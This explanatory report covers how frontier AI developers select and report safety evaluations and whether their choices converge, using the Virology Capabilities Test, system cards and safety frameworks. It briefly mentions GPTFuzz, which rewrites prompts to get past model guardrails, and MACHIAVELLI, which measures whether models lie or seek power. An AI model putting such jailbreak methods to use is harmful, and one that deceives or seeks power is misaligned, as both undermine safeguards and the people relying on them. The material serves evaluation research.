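# How AI developers come to use the same safety tests

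## Safety tests, public reports and the meaning of convergence

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release and publish some of the results. No central authority chooses the tests. Each developer writes some in-house, buys others from specialist suppliers and takes others from academic papers. Their choices still overlap, for several possible reasons. One developer may have imitated another, or both may employ people from the same small circle of experts or buy from the same supplier. They may also be keeping a joint promise or obeying a law. Telling these causes apart requires terms for the tests and for the ways in which two sets of tests can be alike.

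### Kinds of test

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model is able to do in a risky field such as biology or hacking. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed. According to *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, the test has 322 questions, illustrated with original micrographs and photographs, and checks whether a model can give practical troubleshooting help in viral research. A high score is evidence that the model knows how to help, but a different test is needed to measure whether it would agree to help a stranger with bad intentions.

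Alignment evaluations try to measure a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists MACHIAVELLI among these attempts. MACHIAVELLI has a model play text adventure games and records whether it lies, harms others or seeks power while pursuing its goal.

MACHIAVELLI and the VCT are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A refusal benchmark consists of requests that a model should refuse, and the model's score is the share it refuses. Yu and colleagues reproduce figures from one called AIR 2024, on which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism.

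Red-teaming is a less fixed kind of test, in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways to make the model misbehave. GPTFuzz, an automated tool, repeatedly rewrites a stock of seed prompts to find versions that get past the model's guardrails. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under stated conditions. The conditions matter a good deal, since an attacker with a thousand tries is normally more likely to succeed than one with ten. Of the 210 published benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 are the fixed kind, which check for known risks with prepared triggers, and 33 look for new variations.

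### From a score to a release decision

A developer publishes its test results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model (some developers call it a model card). Beforehand, it publishes a safety framework, a policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic issued the first safety framework in September 2023. METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to start the practice of publishing these frameworks, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them.

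OpenAI's framework illustrates the route from threat model to safeguards. Staff first draw up a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI model could lead to severe harm, and an internal safety group approves it. From the threat model they derive capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then evaluates the model and judges whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

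Outsiders have difficulty seeing how a developer judges what its test scores mean. No percentage on a virology test is equivalent to "meaningful help for a novice". A few companies, including xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but METR notes that most do not. Developers often compare the model with human experts, because a model that scores well below them on a relevant test is probably not yet dangerous in that respect. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the system cards for three models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a list of things an outside reader needs to know. In none of them did the developer specify concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion about the model's abilities, so readers had no full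 account of how the scores led to that conclusion.

The frameworks also change, so any statement that two developers have similar policies needs a date. Anthropic's framework was at version 2.2 when METR made its December 2025 comparison, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

### Similarity and convergence

Convergence here means a rise over time in the similarity of developers' testing choices, whatever its cause. Two developers that run the same five tests today may have run the same five tests three years ago, in which case they are similar but have not converged. Showing convergence therefore requires observations from at least two dates, compared using the same measure.

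*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews some four decades of sociological research on why organisations resemble one another. It finds that most studies assume organisations in a field grow more alike, and few check whether they do. Those that check disagree. Kraatz and Zajac found that the programmes of American colleges grew less alike as the field matured. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge studied British public bodies and found high similarity when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much lower similarity when they measured convergence on a common practice in the same organisations.

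Readers can make the same mistake about AI safety frameworks. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared in August 2024, three companies had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025, twelve did. This growth doesn't show that the policies had become more alike, and the newcomers brought some variety. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR singles out Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks for addressing risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes.

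### Five levels at which choices can coincide

Boxenbaum and Jonsson ask in what respect organizations are similar. They describe work by Meyer, Scott and Strang, who found that American school systems were more alike at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels, closer to the teaching. Safety tests may show a similar pattern, and it helps to separate five levels at which developers can be alike. Developers can choose the same risk area, such as biological weapons, and set the same threshold of dangerous ability within it. They can use the same named test and run it by the same procedure, which covers prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring. They can also report the result in the same form.

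The VCT can be compared on all five, because all three system cards in Reed and colleagues' study contain a version of it. The table's rows on risk area and threshold are based on the frameworks METR compared in December 2025, and the other rows are based on the system cards of spring 2025.

| Level | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk area | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
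| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, measured against the tools of 2021 | Help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale, measured against a world without generative AI |
| Named test | VCT | VCT | VCT |
| Procedure | Choose every correct answer | Choose the single correct answer | Choose the single correct answer |
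| Reporting | Human expert score, no labelled confidence interval | Human expert score, no labelled confidence interval | Labelled confidence interval, no human expert score |

The three developers agree closely on the risk area. Their thresholds are similar, but differ in who receives the help and what the help is measured against. All three name the same test, but their procedures differ.

That difference in procedure is large enough that Anthropic's VCT score can't be directly compared with OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% in the single-answer format, so the new model seemed to know no more practical virology than the old one. SecureBio later ran both models in the harder format, where a model must find the whole set of correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation,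 meaning that models score so near the top of what the test can measure that it no longer separates them.

Reporting can change the message as well. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on its chemical and biological benchmarks, and the natural conclusion was that the new model did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then stood above the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, a more worrying picture. (Their comparison has a flaw that they point out themselves: the experts had sat the harder format of the VCT and the model the easier one.)

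Developers can converge at one level without converging at the others. For example, a developer can adopt a rival's way of presenting results, including confidence intervals, while using none of its tests.

### A measure of overlap and its blind spots

For named tests there is a simple measure. Write down the set of tests that developer A uses and the set that developer B uses, and divide the number they share by the number that at least one of them uses:

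overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Statisticians call this the Jaccard index. It runs from 0, when the developers have no tests in common, to 1, when their lists are identical. Suppose developer A uses tests {a, b, c, d} and developer B uses {c, d, e}. They share two tests, c and d, out of five in total, so the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4.

If B adds test b a year later, its list becomes {b, c, d, e} and the overlap rises to 3/5 = 0.6, which is convergence in the ordinary sense. If instead B changes nothing and A drops a and b because its models now answer every question in them correctly, A's list shrinks to {c, d}. The overlap then rises even more, to 2/3 or about 0.67, although neither has adopted a new test. So to interpret a rise in the index, readers also need to see from the lists which tests were added and which were dropped.

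Unreported tests are a more serious problem. If B also ran a and b but left them out of its system card, the true overlap in the original example is 4/5 = 0.8, twice what an outsider would calculate. Differences in how developers run tests with the same name can instead lower the overlap. If A and B run test c in formats as different as the two versions of the VCT, and an analyst counts these as separate tests, only d remains in common, out of six, and the overlap falls to 1/6, about 0.17. The overlap for the same two developers can therefore be 0.17, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on what they disclose and what the analyst counts as the same test.

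The analyst also has to decide what counts as one test. LAB-Bench, a collection of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, comes in parts. Anthropic used four of them for Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind used three of those four for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two developers match fully on LAB-Bench if it counts as one test, but only on three out of four if each part counts separately. Differences in list length also limit the overlap. A developer that reports three tests cannot have an overlap above 0.25 with one that reports twelve, even if all three are on the longer list.

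Counting only benchmarks misses much of the testing, and misses more for some developers than others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* puts benchmarks at around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest, which includes red-teaming and trials with human participants, is harder to match across companies because the tests often have no common name.

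Scores can fail to be comparable even when the test and the procedure are the same. In a pre-release assessment, SecureBio compared a new model with earlier ones on two of its other biology tests. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored well on those they answered. Evaluators can count a refusal as a wrong answer, a safe answer or a missing one, and readers can't tell which from the name of the test.

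### Four explanations

If the overlap between two developers' tests has really risen, there are four broad explanations. The first is copying, where one developer adopts a test because another uses it. (Economists call this herding, and their models of when it is rational come later.) The second is a common cause. Both developers may respond to the same scientific findings, recruit from the same pool of staff or buy from the same supplier, without either needing to look at the other. The third is agreement, where they jointly promise to do the same kind of thing. The fourth is compulsion, where someone with the power to punish them requires it.

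This division draws partly on the best-known theory of why organisations grow alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, managers make them more similar even while trying to change them. A field includes suppliers and regulators as well as rivals, so SecureBio and the California legislature would belong to the same field as OpenAI. DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures. Under mimetic pressure, organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and an idea of proper practice and carry both from employer to employer. Coercive pressure comes from the state or anyone else the organisation depends on.

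DiMaggio and Powell's argument grew out of watching consultants at work in WNET, a New York public television station facing large budget cuts, as Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. The station depended on government money and had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. The consultants recommended a more top-down structure, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell likened consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, spreading a few organisational models across the country. A supplier that sells one virology test to every AI developer plays a similar role.

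Copying can usefully be paired with mimetic pressure, common cause with normative pressure and compulsion with coercive pressure, but the match is loose. Mimetic pressure in the 1983 theory comes mainly from uncertainty, whereas a developer may copy a test whose merits it fully understands, because borrowing takes less work than inventing. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, discusses such deliberate borrowing under "attraction", his name for the normative mechanism. Careful sociologists could therefore disagree about whether a given case of copying is mimetic or normative.

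Common cause is a wider category than normative pressure, which covers shared training well enough but not shared science. If two developers read the same evidence that models are getting better at virology, and each decides on its own to test for it, both are adapting sensibly to the same circumstances. Older theories of organisation explained similarity this way, and DiMaggio and Powell set out to offer an alternative.

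DiMaggio and Powell's scheme has no separate category for agreement. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to evaluate their models for severe risks and to take measures against those risks. The commitments were voluntary, but coercion in DiMaggio and Powell's sense includes informal pressure and the expectations of society, and a public promise made at a summit of governments involves some of both.

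Compulsion, conversely, is narrower than coercive pressure. In the sociologists' sense, a large customer that insists on a certificate before it will buy exerts coercive pressure, even if no law requires the certificate. A law may apply to only some of the five levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Since developers choose whether to sign, the Code falls somewhere between agreement and compulsion. As METR quotes them, both provisions concern thresholds and neither names a test.

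Beckert adds competition as a fourth mechanism and argues, more basically, that all four can push organisations apart as well as together. A dominant power may prefer to keep its dependants different, as colonial governments did. Established institutions also tend to reinforce themselves, so organisations that started on separate paths stay on them. Similarly, a developer with years of results from an in-house test has reason to keep it, because switching would break the comparison with its earlier models. Evidence that developers face a common pressure therefore does not prove that they have converged.

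An organisation can also conform only on the surface, adopting the expected structure and gaining the approval that goes with it while carrying on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. In safety testing, a developer might run a version of a respected test that is too easy to reveal anything, then name the test in its system card. OpenAI's use of the easier VCT format is weak evidence of decoupling, because SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format only after o3's system card came out.

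### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

The order in which developers adopt a test is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is weak evidence of whether they copied each other. Two developers that adopt a test in the same week probably did not copy each other. A gap between them proves less, because the later developer may have copied the earlier one or may have reacted more slowly to the same research paper. System cards are also dated by the model's release, and the developer may have been using the test for months by then.

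Citations are slightly better evidence of how B came to use a test. If B's staff cite A's system card when they introduce the test, they at least knew that A used it. If they cite only the test's creators, it becomes more likely that both companies got the test from the same source. But a company has little reason to advertise that it followed a rival, so a missing citation is only weak evidence that B didn't follow A.

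Shared quirks and errors are better evidence of a common source than shared sensible choices, because two developers are unlikely to arrive at the same accident independently. Editors of old manuscripts reason the same way when they treat two copies with the same slip as descendants of one ancestor. The VCT provides a modest example. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI, for o3, and Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both used an early variant whose questions differed slightly from the final set. OpenAI's system card came out on 16 April 2025 and Google DeepMind's on 27 June. Between those dates, on 22 May, Anthropic reported results in the harder format. The variant that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used almost certainly came from a common source, but this is no reason to think that Google DeepMind took the test from OpenAI, since SecureBio could have supplied both.

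A shared contractor can be identified from licences, acknowledgements and the contractor's own publicity. If a law led companies to adopt the same tests, adoptions should cluster before it takes effect, and companies it doesn't cover should change less or later. Those companies are the closest thing to a control group available.

The evidence often fits more than one explanation, as with the spread of safety frameworks. Three companies had a framework before the Seoul summit, and nine more had one by the end of 2025, which looks like the effect of an agreement. But the nine could also read the three existing frameworks, so some copying is likely. METR is a common source too, since it introduced the idea in 2023 and now offers example drafts and invites developers to get in touch. The dates alone don't show how much the agreement, copying and METR each contributed.

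### A hard case: one supplier, two customers

Suppose that developers A and B both license the VCT from SecureBio, a case close to real life. Two of SecureBio's directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), report in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's year, that it licenses evaluations to several frontier developers, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its benchmarks in model cards or risk frameworks. Did A and B come to use the same test through copying, common cause, agreement or compulsion?

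Developers A and B have the same questions because they bought them from the same supplier. A shared supplier can also explain similarities in procedure and reporting. In its own assessments, SecureBio keeps some tasks private to check whether a model does suspiciously better on those that outsiders have seen. It adds canary strings, which are distinctive bits of text that help detect whether a test has leaked into training data. It also does not allow developers to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. Two assessments done on these terms will look alike even if neither developer has read the other's system card.

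The shared supplier doesn't explain why A and B both decided to buy the test. B's staff may have ordered it after reading about it in A's system card. That would be copying, and the only written record would be a contract with SecureBio. A list of well-known customers in a supplier's annual review could also lead a company not yet on it to buy the test. Or a virologist at B may have looked at the available tests and thought this one was the best.

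There is some evidence that the researchers behind the test contacted AI developers first. According to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, they sent their results to the major developers months before publication. Anthropic included VCT results in its system cards. xAI pledged virology safeguards for later versions of its model Grok in a published risk management framework. OpenAI told TIME that it had added safeguards against biological risks to its newest models, and Google declined to comment. Contact with all the developers at about the same time favours a common cause over copying, though their different responses suggest that each company still decided for itself what to do.

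Some agreement comes at an earlier stage. The Frontier Model Forum supported the development of the VCT through its work with a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund. If A and B are both members, their industry body backed the test before either of them licensed it. That backing does not commit them to using the test, but it connects them more closely than sharing a supplier would. Compulsion has played little part so far, but that could change. SecureBio also has a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a share in an EU AI Office contract to deliver biological evaluations. A regulator that comes to know a test through such work might one day ask for it by name.

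A common cause, with some collective backing, probably best explains the content of the test, but whether B copied A in deciding to buy it remains an open question. That depends on what B would have done if A had not used the test. The date of B's first enquiry to SecureBio would help answer this, as would any reasons B's staff wrote down at the time. Later behaviour might also help, because if A drops the test and B keeps paying for it, B probably had its own reasons.

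## How a developer chooses its safety tests

A developer that chooses a test for its own reasons normally starts with a harm it wants to rule out. It then has to work out how the harm could happen, what level of ability would be alarming, which task can stand in for that ability, how hard to try to get the model to do the task, what score should cause concern and how much to tell the public. Two developers that start with the same harm can make different choices at any of these steps.

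Anthropic's safety testing for biological weapons risks in 2026 is a useful example because the company sometimes states why it picked a test. The main source is its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, which also covers Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards for general release. Anthropic's reports were among the more detailed that Reed and colleagues could find in 2025, so other developers' choices are probably harder to follow.

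### From a harm to a task

Under risk management standards, an organisation should first set its scope and criteria, and then look for ways in which harm could arise. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. A developer is unlikely to test for a harm it has not listed.

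Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, each with its own threshold. In the first, CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, try to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. An AI model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps them. In the second, CB-2, a well-resourced team tries to develop a new weapon, and its main obstacle is that very few people in the world have the necessary expertise. An AI model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can do the work of those experts.

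Crossing a threshold calls for stricter safeguards, which Anthropic describes as an if-then commitment. The company also rewords its thresholds from time to time. On 26 May 2026, it changed the novel-weapons threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the framework's version log (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers use substitute tasks to test whether a model would help build a weapon, because they can't have someone build one. For CB-1, Anthropic uses two long tasks in which the model plans how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of DNA-synthesis companies, and the VCT. For CB-2, it uses two tests from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from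 an experiment it knows nothing about. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, Anthropic calls the RNA test "an early indicator, necessary but insufficient" of the ability to design novel biological sequences. Its stated reason for the test is that such design is useful for making many kinds of weapons, from enhanced pathogens to new toxins, so progress in it raises the risk of all of them at once. On this reasoning, a low score is reassuring because the model lacks something a weapon-maker would need, but a high score doesn't show whether the model has the rest.

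The steps need not happen in the textbook order. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than the RNA task. It traced that task to a system card of 28 May 2026, two days after the revised threshold took effect. Two days is too short to derive a test from new wording, so Anthropic almost certainly already had the task.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

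A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Safety training makes these two cases harder to tell apart, since a model that refuses dangerous questions looks ignorant. Anthropic therefore runs many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the refusal training removed. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also tests several snapshots from different points in training, and for Opus 5 it reported the highest score among them.

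Test results also depend on how much time and computing power a model gets. On the RNA task, each model had eight attempts. Each attempt allowed two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the units in which models read and write text. The human participants had two to three hours. In a second version, the model also received eight graded reports of earlier attempts and had 24 hours to improve on them. Opus 5 matched or beat the older Mythos 5 in the shorter version but did slightly worse on most measures in the longer one.

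In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step before answering. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities. Outsiders have little chance of checking such judgements. Reed and colleagues studied three system cards and found that none fully described how the developer drew out the model's performance. They suggest that developers may withhold these details because they could help attackers or be commercially valuable.

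### Pass marks

Anthropic calls its pass marks "benchmarks of notable capability". For Opus 5, the biological ones were as follows.

| Test | Threat model | Pass mark | Opus 5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| VCT | CB-1 | Average score of human experts, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Evading DNA screening | CB-1 | Low concern: success for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
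| RNA design and prediction | CB-2 | First mark: better than three quarters of the human participants. Second mark: better than the best of them | Passed the first |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model, using reasoning alone | Passed |

Readers can tell what a pass mark means when it is based on human scores. But the VCT's pass mark now does little to distinguish between models, because Opus 5 scored more than two and a half times the expert average.

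Developers can also change a test's pass mark. In July, Anthropic defined "high concern" on the DNA test as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it defined it as meeting all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, a much higher threshold, and gave no reason for the difference where it set out the definitions. Opus 5 succeeded for seven pathogens in the July card, while Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one in September. Anthropic may have counted something different each time, so the lower figure may not mean that the newer model was much worse at the task.

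### Practical constraints

Cost is the most obvious constraint on which tests a developer runs. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials because it had concluded that Opus 5's capabilities did not go beyond those of Mythos 5. Uplift trials measure how much better people do with the model's help than without it. The reasoning is a little circular, because the human trials are some of the best evidence on whether Opus 5 is more capable, and it had matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on the automated tests. But Anthropic also had evidence from a small protein design experiment, described below.

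Developers have little time to test a model before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required new evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round three days late and explained that the delay had let its staff draw out the model's abilities better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A developer on a tight schedule is less likely to choose a test that takes weeks to run properly, however informative the test is.

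Experts are scarce, and they disagree. Of the chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. With a panel this small, the choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of test. Developers therefore have a clear reason to use a supplier that has already collected human results. Dyno, for example, had given its RNA task to 57 people from the US job market in machine learning for biology since 2018, and it graded the models by the same rubric.

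Secrecy limits what developers can put in a test and what they can publish about it. Reed and colleagues describe a set of 33 unpublished questions on biological weapons, used for Claude Opus 4. Readers can't tell whether the questions measure recall of facts or the ability to plan. Developers can get around this problem by testing a harmless task related to the dangerous one. In a test of Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. The plant pathologists among them did only marginally better than the general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. This suggests the model made up for much of the difference in expertise. It is uncertain how far the result applies to weapons work, because defending a crop and attacking people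 require different knowledge.

Leakage and saturation make tests less useful. If the questions reach the internet, later models may train on them and score well from memory. Dyno's sequences are unpublished, so Anthropic is highly confident that models haven't seen them. Saturation is harder to avoid. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

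Because test questions can leak, each developer has a reason to keep its tests private, which should make published tests less alike. But a specialist supplier can offer the same unpublished questions to several developers, so a private test may end up being used by more developers than a public one.

Developers tend to keep old tests for continuity. For the RNA task, Anthropic found that two new measures were better at separating recent models, but kept its pass marks on the old measures for consistency with earlier cards. Even routine maintenance can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Before testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated its version of the VCT to support newer models' settings. Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful,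 and that is probably right. If so, a gap of three or four points on the VCT is little evidence of which of two models is more dangerous.

A framework that names particular tests also complicates any change to them. In 2024, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tasks in its policy with ones it considered stronger, and later had to list this among the instances where it might have broken the letter of its own rules.

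### What users and authors of benchmarks report

System cards show the finished selection. To learn how people regard benchmarks in their daily work, researchers have interviewed them.

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues spoke to 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute measure of quality. A low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch based on a benchmark.

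For academics, beating the previous score was often enough, because it got a paper published. Product and policy staff wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and many built their own tests to find out. One participant, who built safety benchmarks, found public ones unsuitable because his company defined safety by its own policy. If two companies forbid different things, they can't use identical tests of whether a model follows their rules. Participants also valued having people try the model by hand, though many said that human judgements were too expensive to collect on a large scale.

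For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. Each interview lasted about an hour, and they took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the interviewees worked in industry and one in academia. The interviewees' work covered topics including bias, toxicity, mental health and human well-being.

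The industry participants said that safety evaluations informed important decisions at their companies, but that these evaluations did not use published benchmarks. They relied on internal red-teaming, usage logs and user feedback, and they kept changing the mix. Some participants did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One had posted his on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any developer had adopted it. He had planned to update it, but had little incentive to do so without feedback. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected models to learn the questions. This could become a vicious circle in which developers don't say which benchmarks they use, authors stop maintaining them, and developers then have less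 reason to use them.

Five interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and social media and do not name the participants' employers, so the four from industry may not work for the companies that build the largest models. The recruitment notice gave misinformation and hate speech as examples of unsafe behaviour, and none of the participants worked mainly on biological weapons or hacking. Li and colleagues also describe an "increasing" gap between what benchmarks are for and what they do in practice, but interviews from a single three-month period cannot show that the gap is growing.

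Anthropic's cards show that at least one developer does use published tests. Anthropic uses the VCT in its formal assessment of biological risk, and both 2026 cards have a section on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public academic test. The participants' account may well be accurate for everyday harms, which a company with millions of users can learn about from their conversations. There is no such supply of ordinary cases for biological weapons, so a prepared test is more valuable there.

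### Deciding and reporting

The interviews and the system cards are easier to reconcile if tests used for decisions are distinguished from tests used for reporting. A test is used for a decision if some plausible result would have changed what the developer did, for example by delaying the release or adding a safeguard. A test is used for reporting if the developer publishes the result, whether for transparency, comparison with earlier models or good publicity. Many tests are used for both, but some are used for only one.

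Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 depended more on a small experiment than on the table of scores from automated tests. Opus 5 roughly equalled Mythos 5 on the automated biological tests, yet Anthropic concluded that it was the weaker model for CB-2 purposes. In the experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and produce 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two tries. In the first it produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and in the second it produced none and gave no output for the last eight hours. Three runs are weak evidence for ranking two models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale. The experiment has no well-known name, and a count of the benchmarks in system cards would miss it.

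Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work in a real laboratory, but it still reported the September result "for completeness". Another high score on the VCT would now change little at Anthropic, because the company already treats its recent models as having CB-1 abilities, as a precaution, and applies the corresponding safeguards.

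Public documents can therefore make developers look more alike than they are. For example, three companies could all publish VCT scores but base their decisions on other evidence: one on expert red-teaming, another on a private trial and the third on its users' behaviour.

Unpublished tests can also make overlap look smaller than it is. Even one company's cards can appear to differ when its practice hasn't changed. Anthropic's July card lists the five biological tests in the table above. Its September card, 39 days later, lists the same five, plus expert red-teaming and the crop-defence exercise. The two cards score 5/7, or about 0.71, on the overlap measure introduced earlier. Anthropic's view of the value of human trials had not changed in those weeks. Under the policy in both cards, it could skip them for models that do not push the frontier, and it had put Opus 5 in that group. Comparisons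 between two companies should therefore use cards for models of similar standing. Otherwise, a difference between a flagship and a lesser model may look like a difference in how the companies test.

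## Which risks and which tests developers report

Several groups of researchers have compared developers, mostly at one or two of the five levels at a time. Together, their comparisons show that developers have less in common at the levels closer to the tests themselves. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared safety frameworks, which cover risk areas and thresholds. A Stanford team counted the named benchmarks that developers report, and other researchers examined how developers run tests and write up the results.

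### Risk areas

METR's December 2025 comparison lists the threats that each of twelve frameworks covers. All but Cohere's include biological weapons, and all but that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, include hacking or malware. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic) list the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. Naver and xAI list "loss of control", a broader category in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation.

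The labels also hide differences in scope. Magic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, cover only biological weapons. OpenAI and Meta cover biological and chemical weapons. Six others, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the same twelve companies for SaferAI and found that nine of them monitor between two and four risk areas. Most don't explain why they left the others out. Cohere is an exception. It says, for example, that studies of self-replicating AI rest on immature methods. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as that it must be plausible and severe, but don't show how the excluded risks fail to meet them. If each company had worked out its list independently, more of them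 would probably have given their reasons. The lack of explanation could be due to copying, but it could also be due to a shared expert opinion that nobody thought needed defending.

OpenAI's published list of risks has since grown. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that METR compared, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. According to a summary by Aesop Academy (2026), the new framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues had used nearly the same four areas as a checklist, and in their study only Google DeepMind covered them all. If self-improvement counts as a form of loss of control, OpenAI's list went from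 sharing three of these four areas with Google DeepMind's to sharing all four.

This convergence is real but limited. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may therefore be describing its risks in the regulators' terms while still making release decisions under its own framework.

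### Thresholds and other commitments

METR also checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. In the table, "model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
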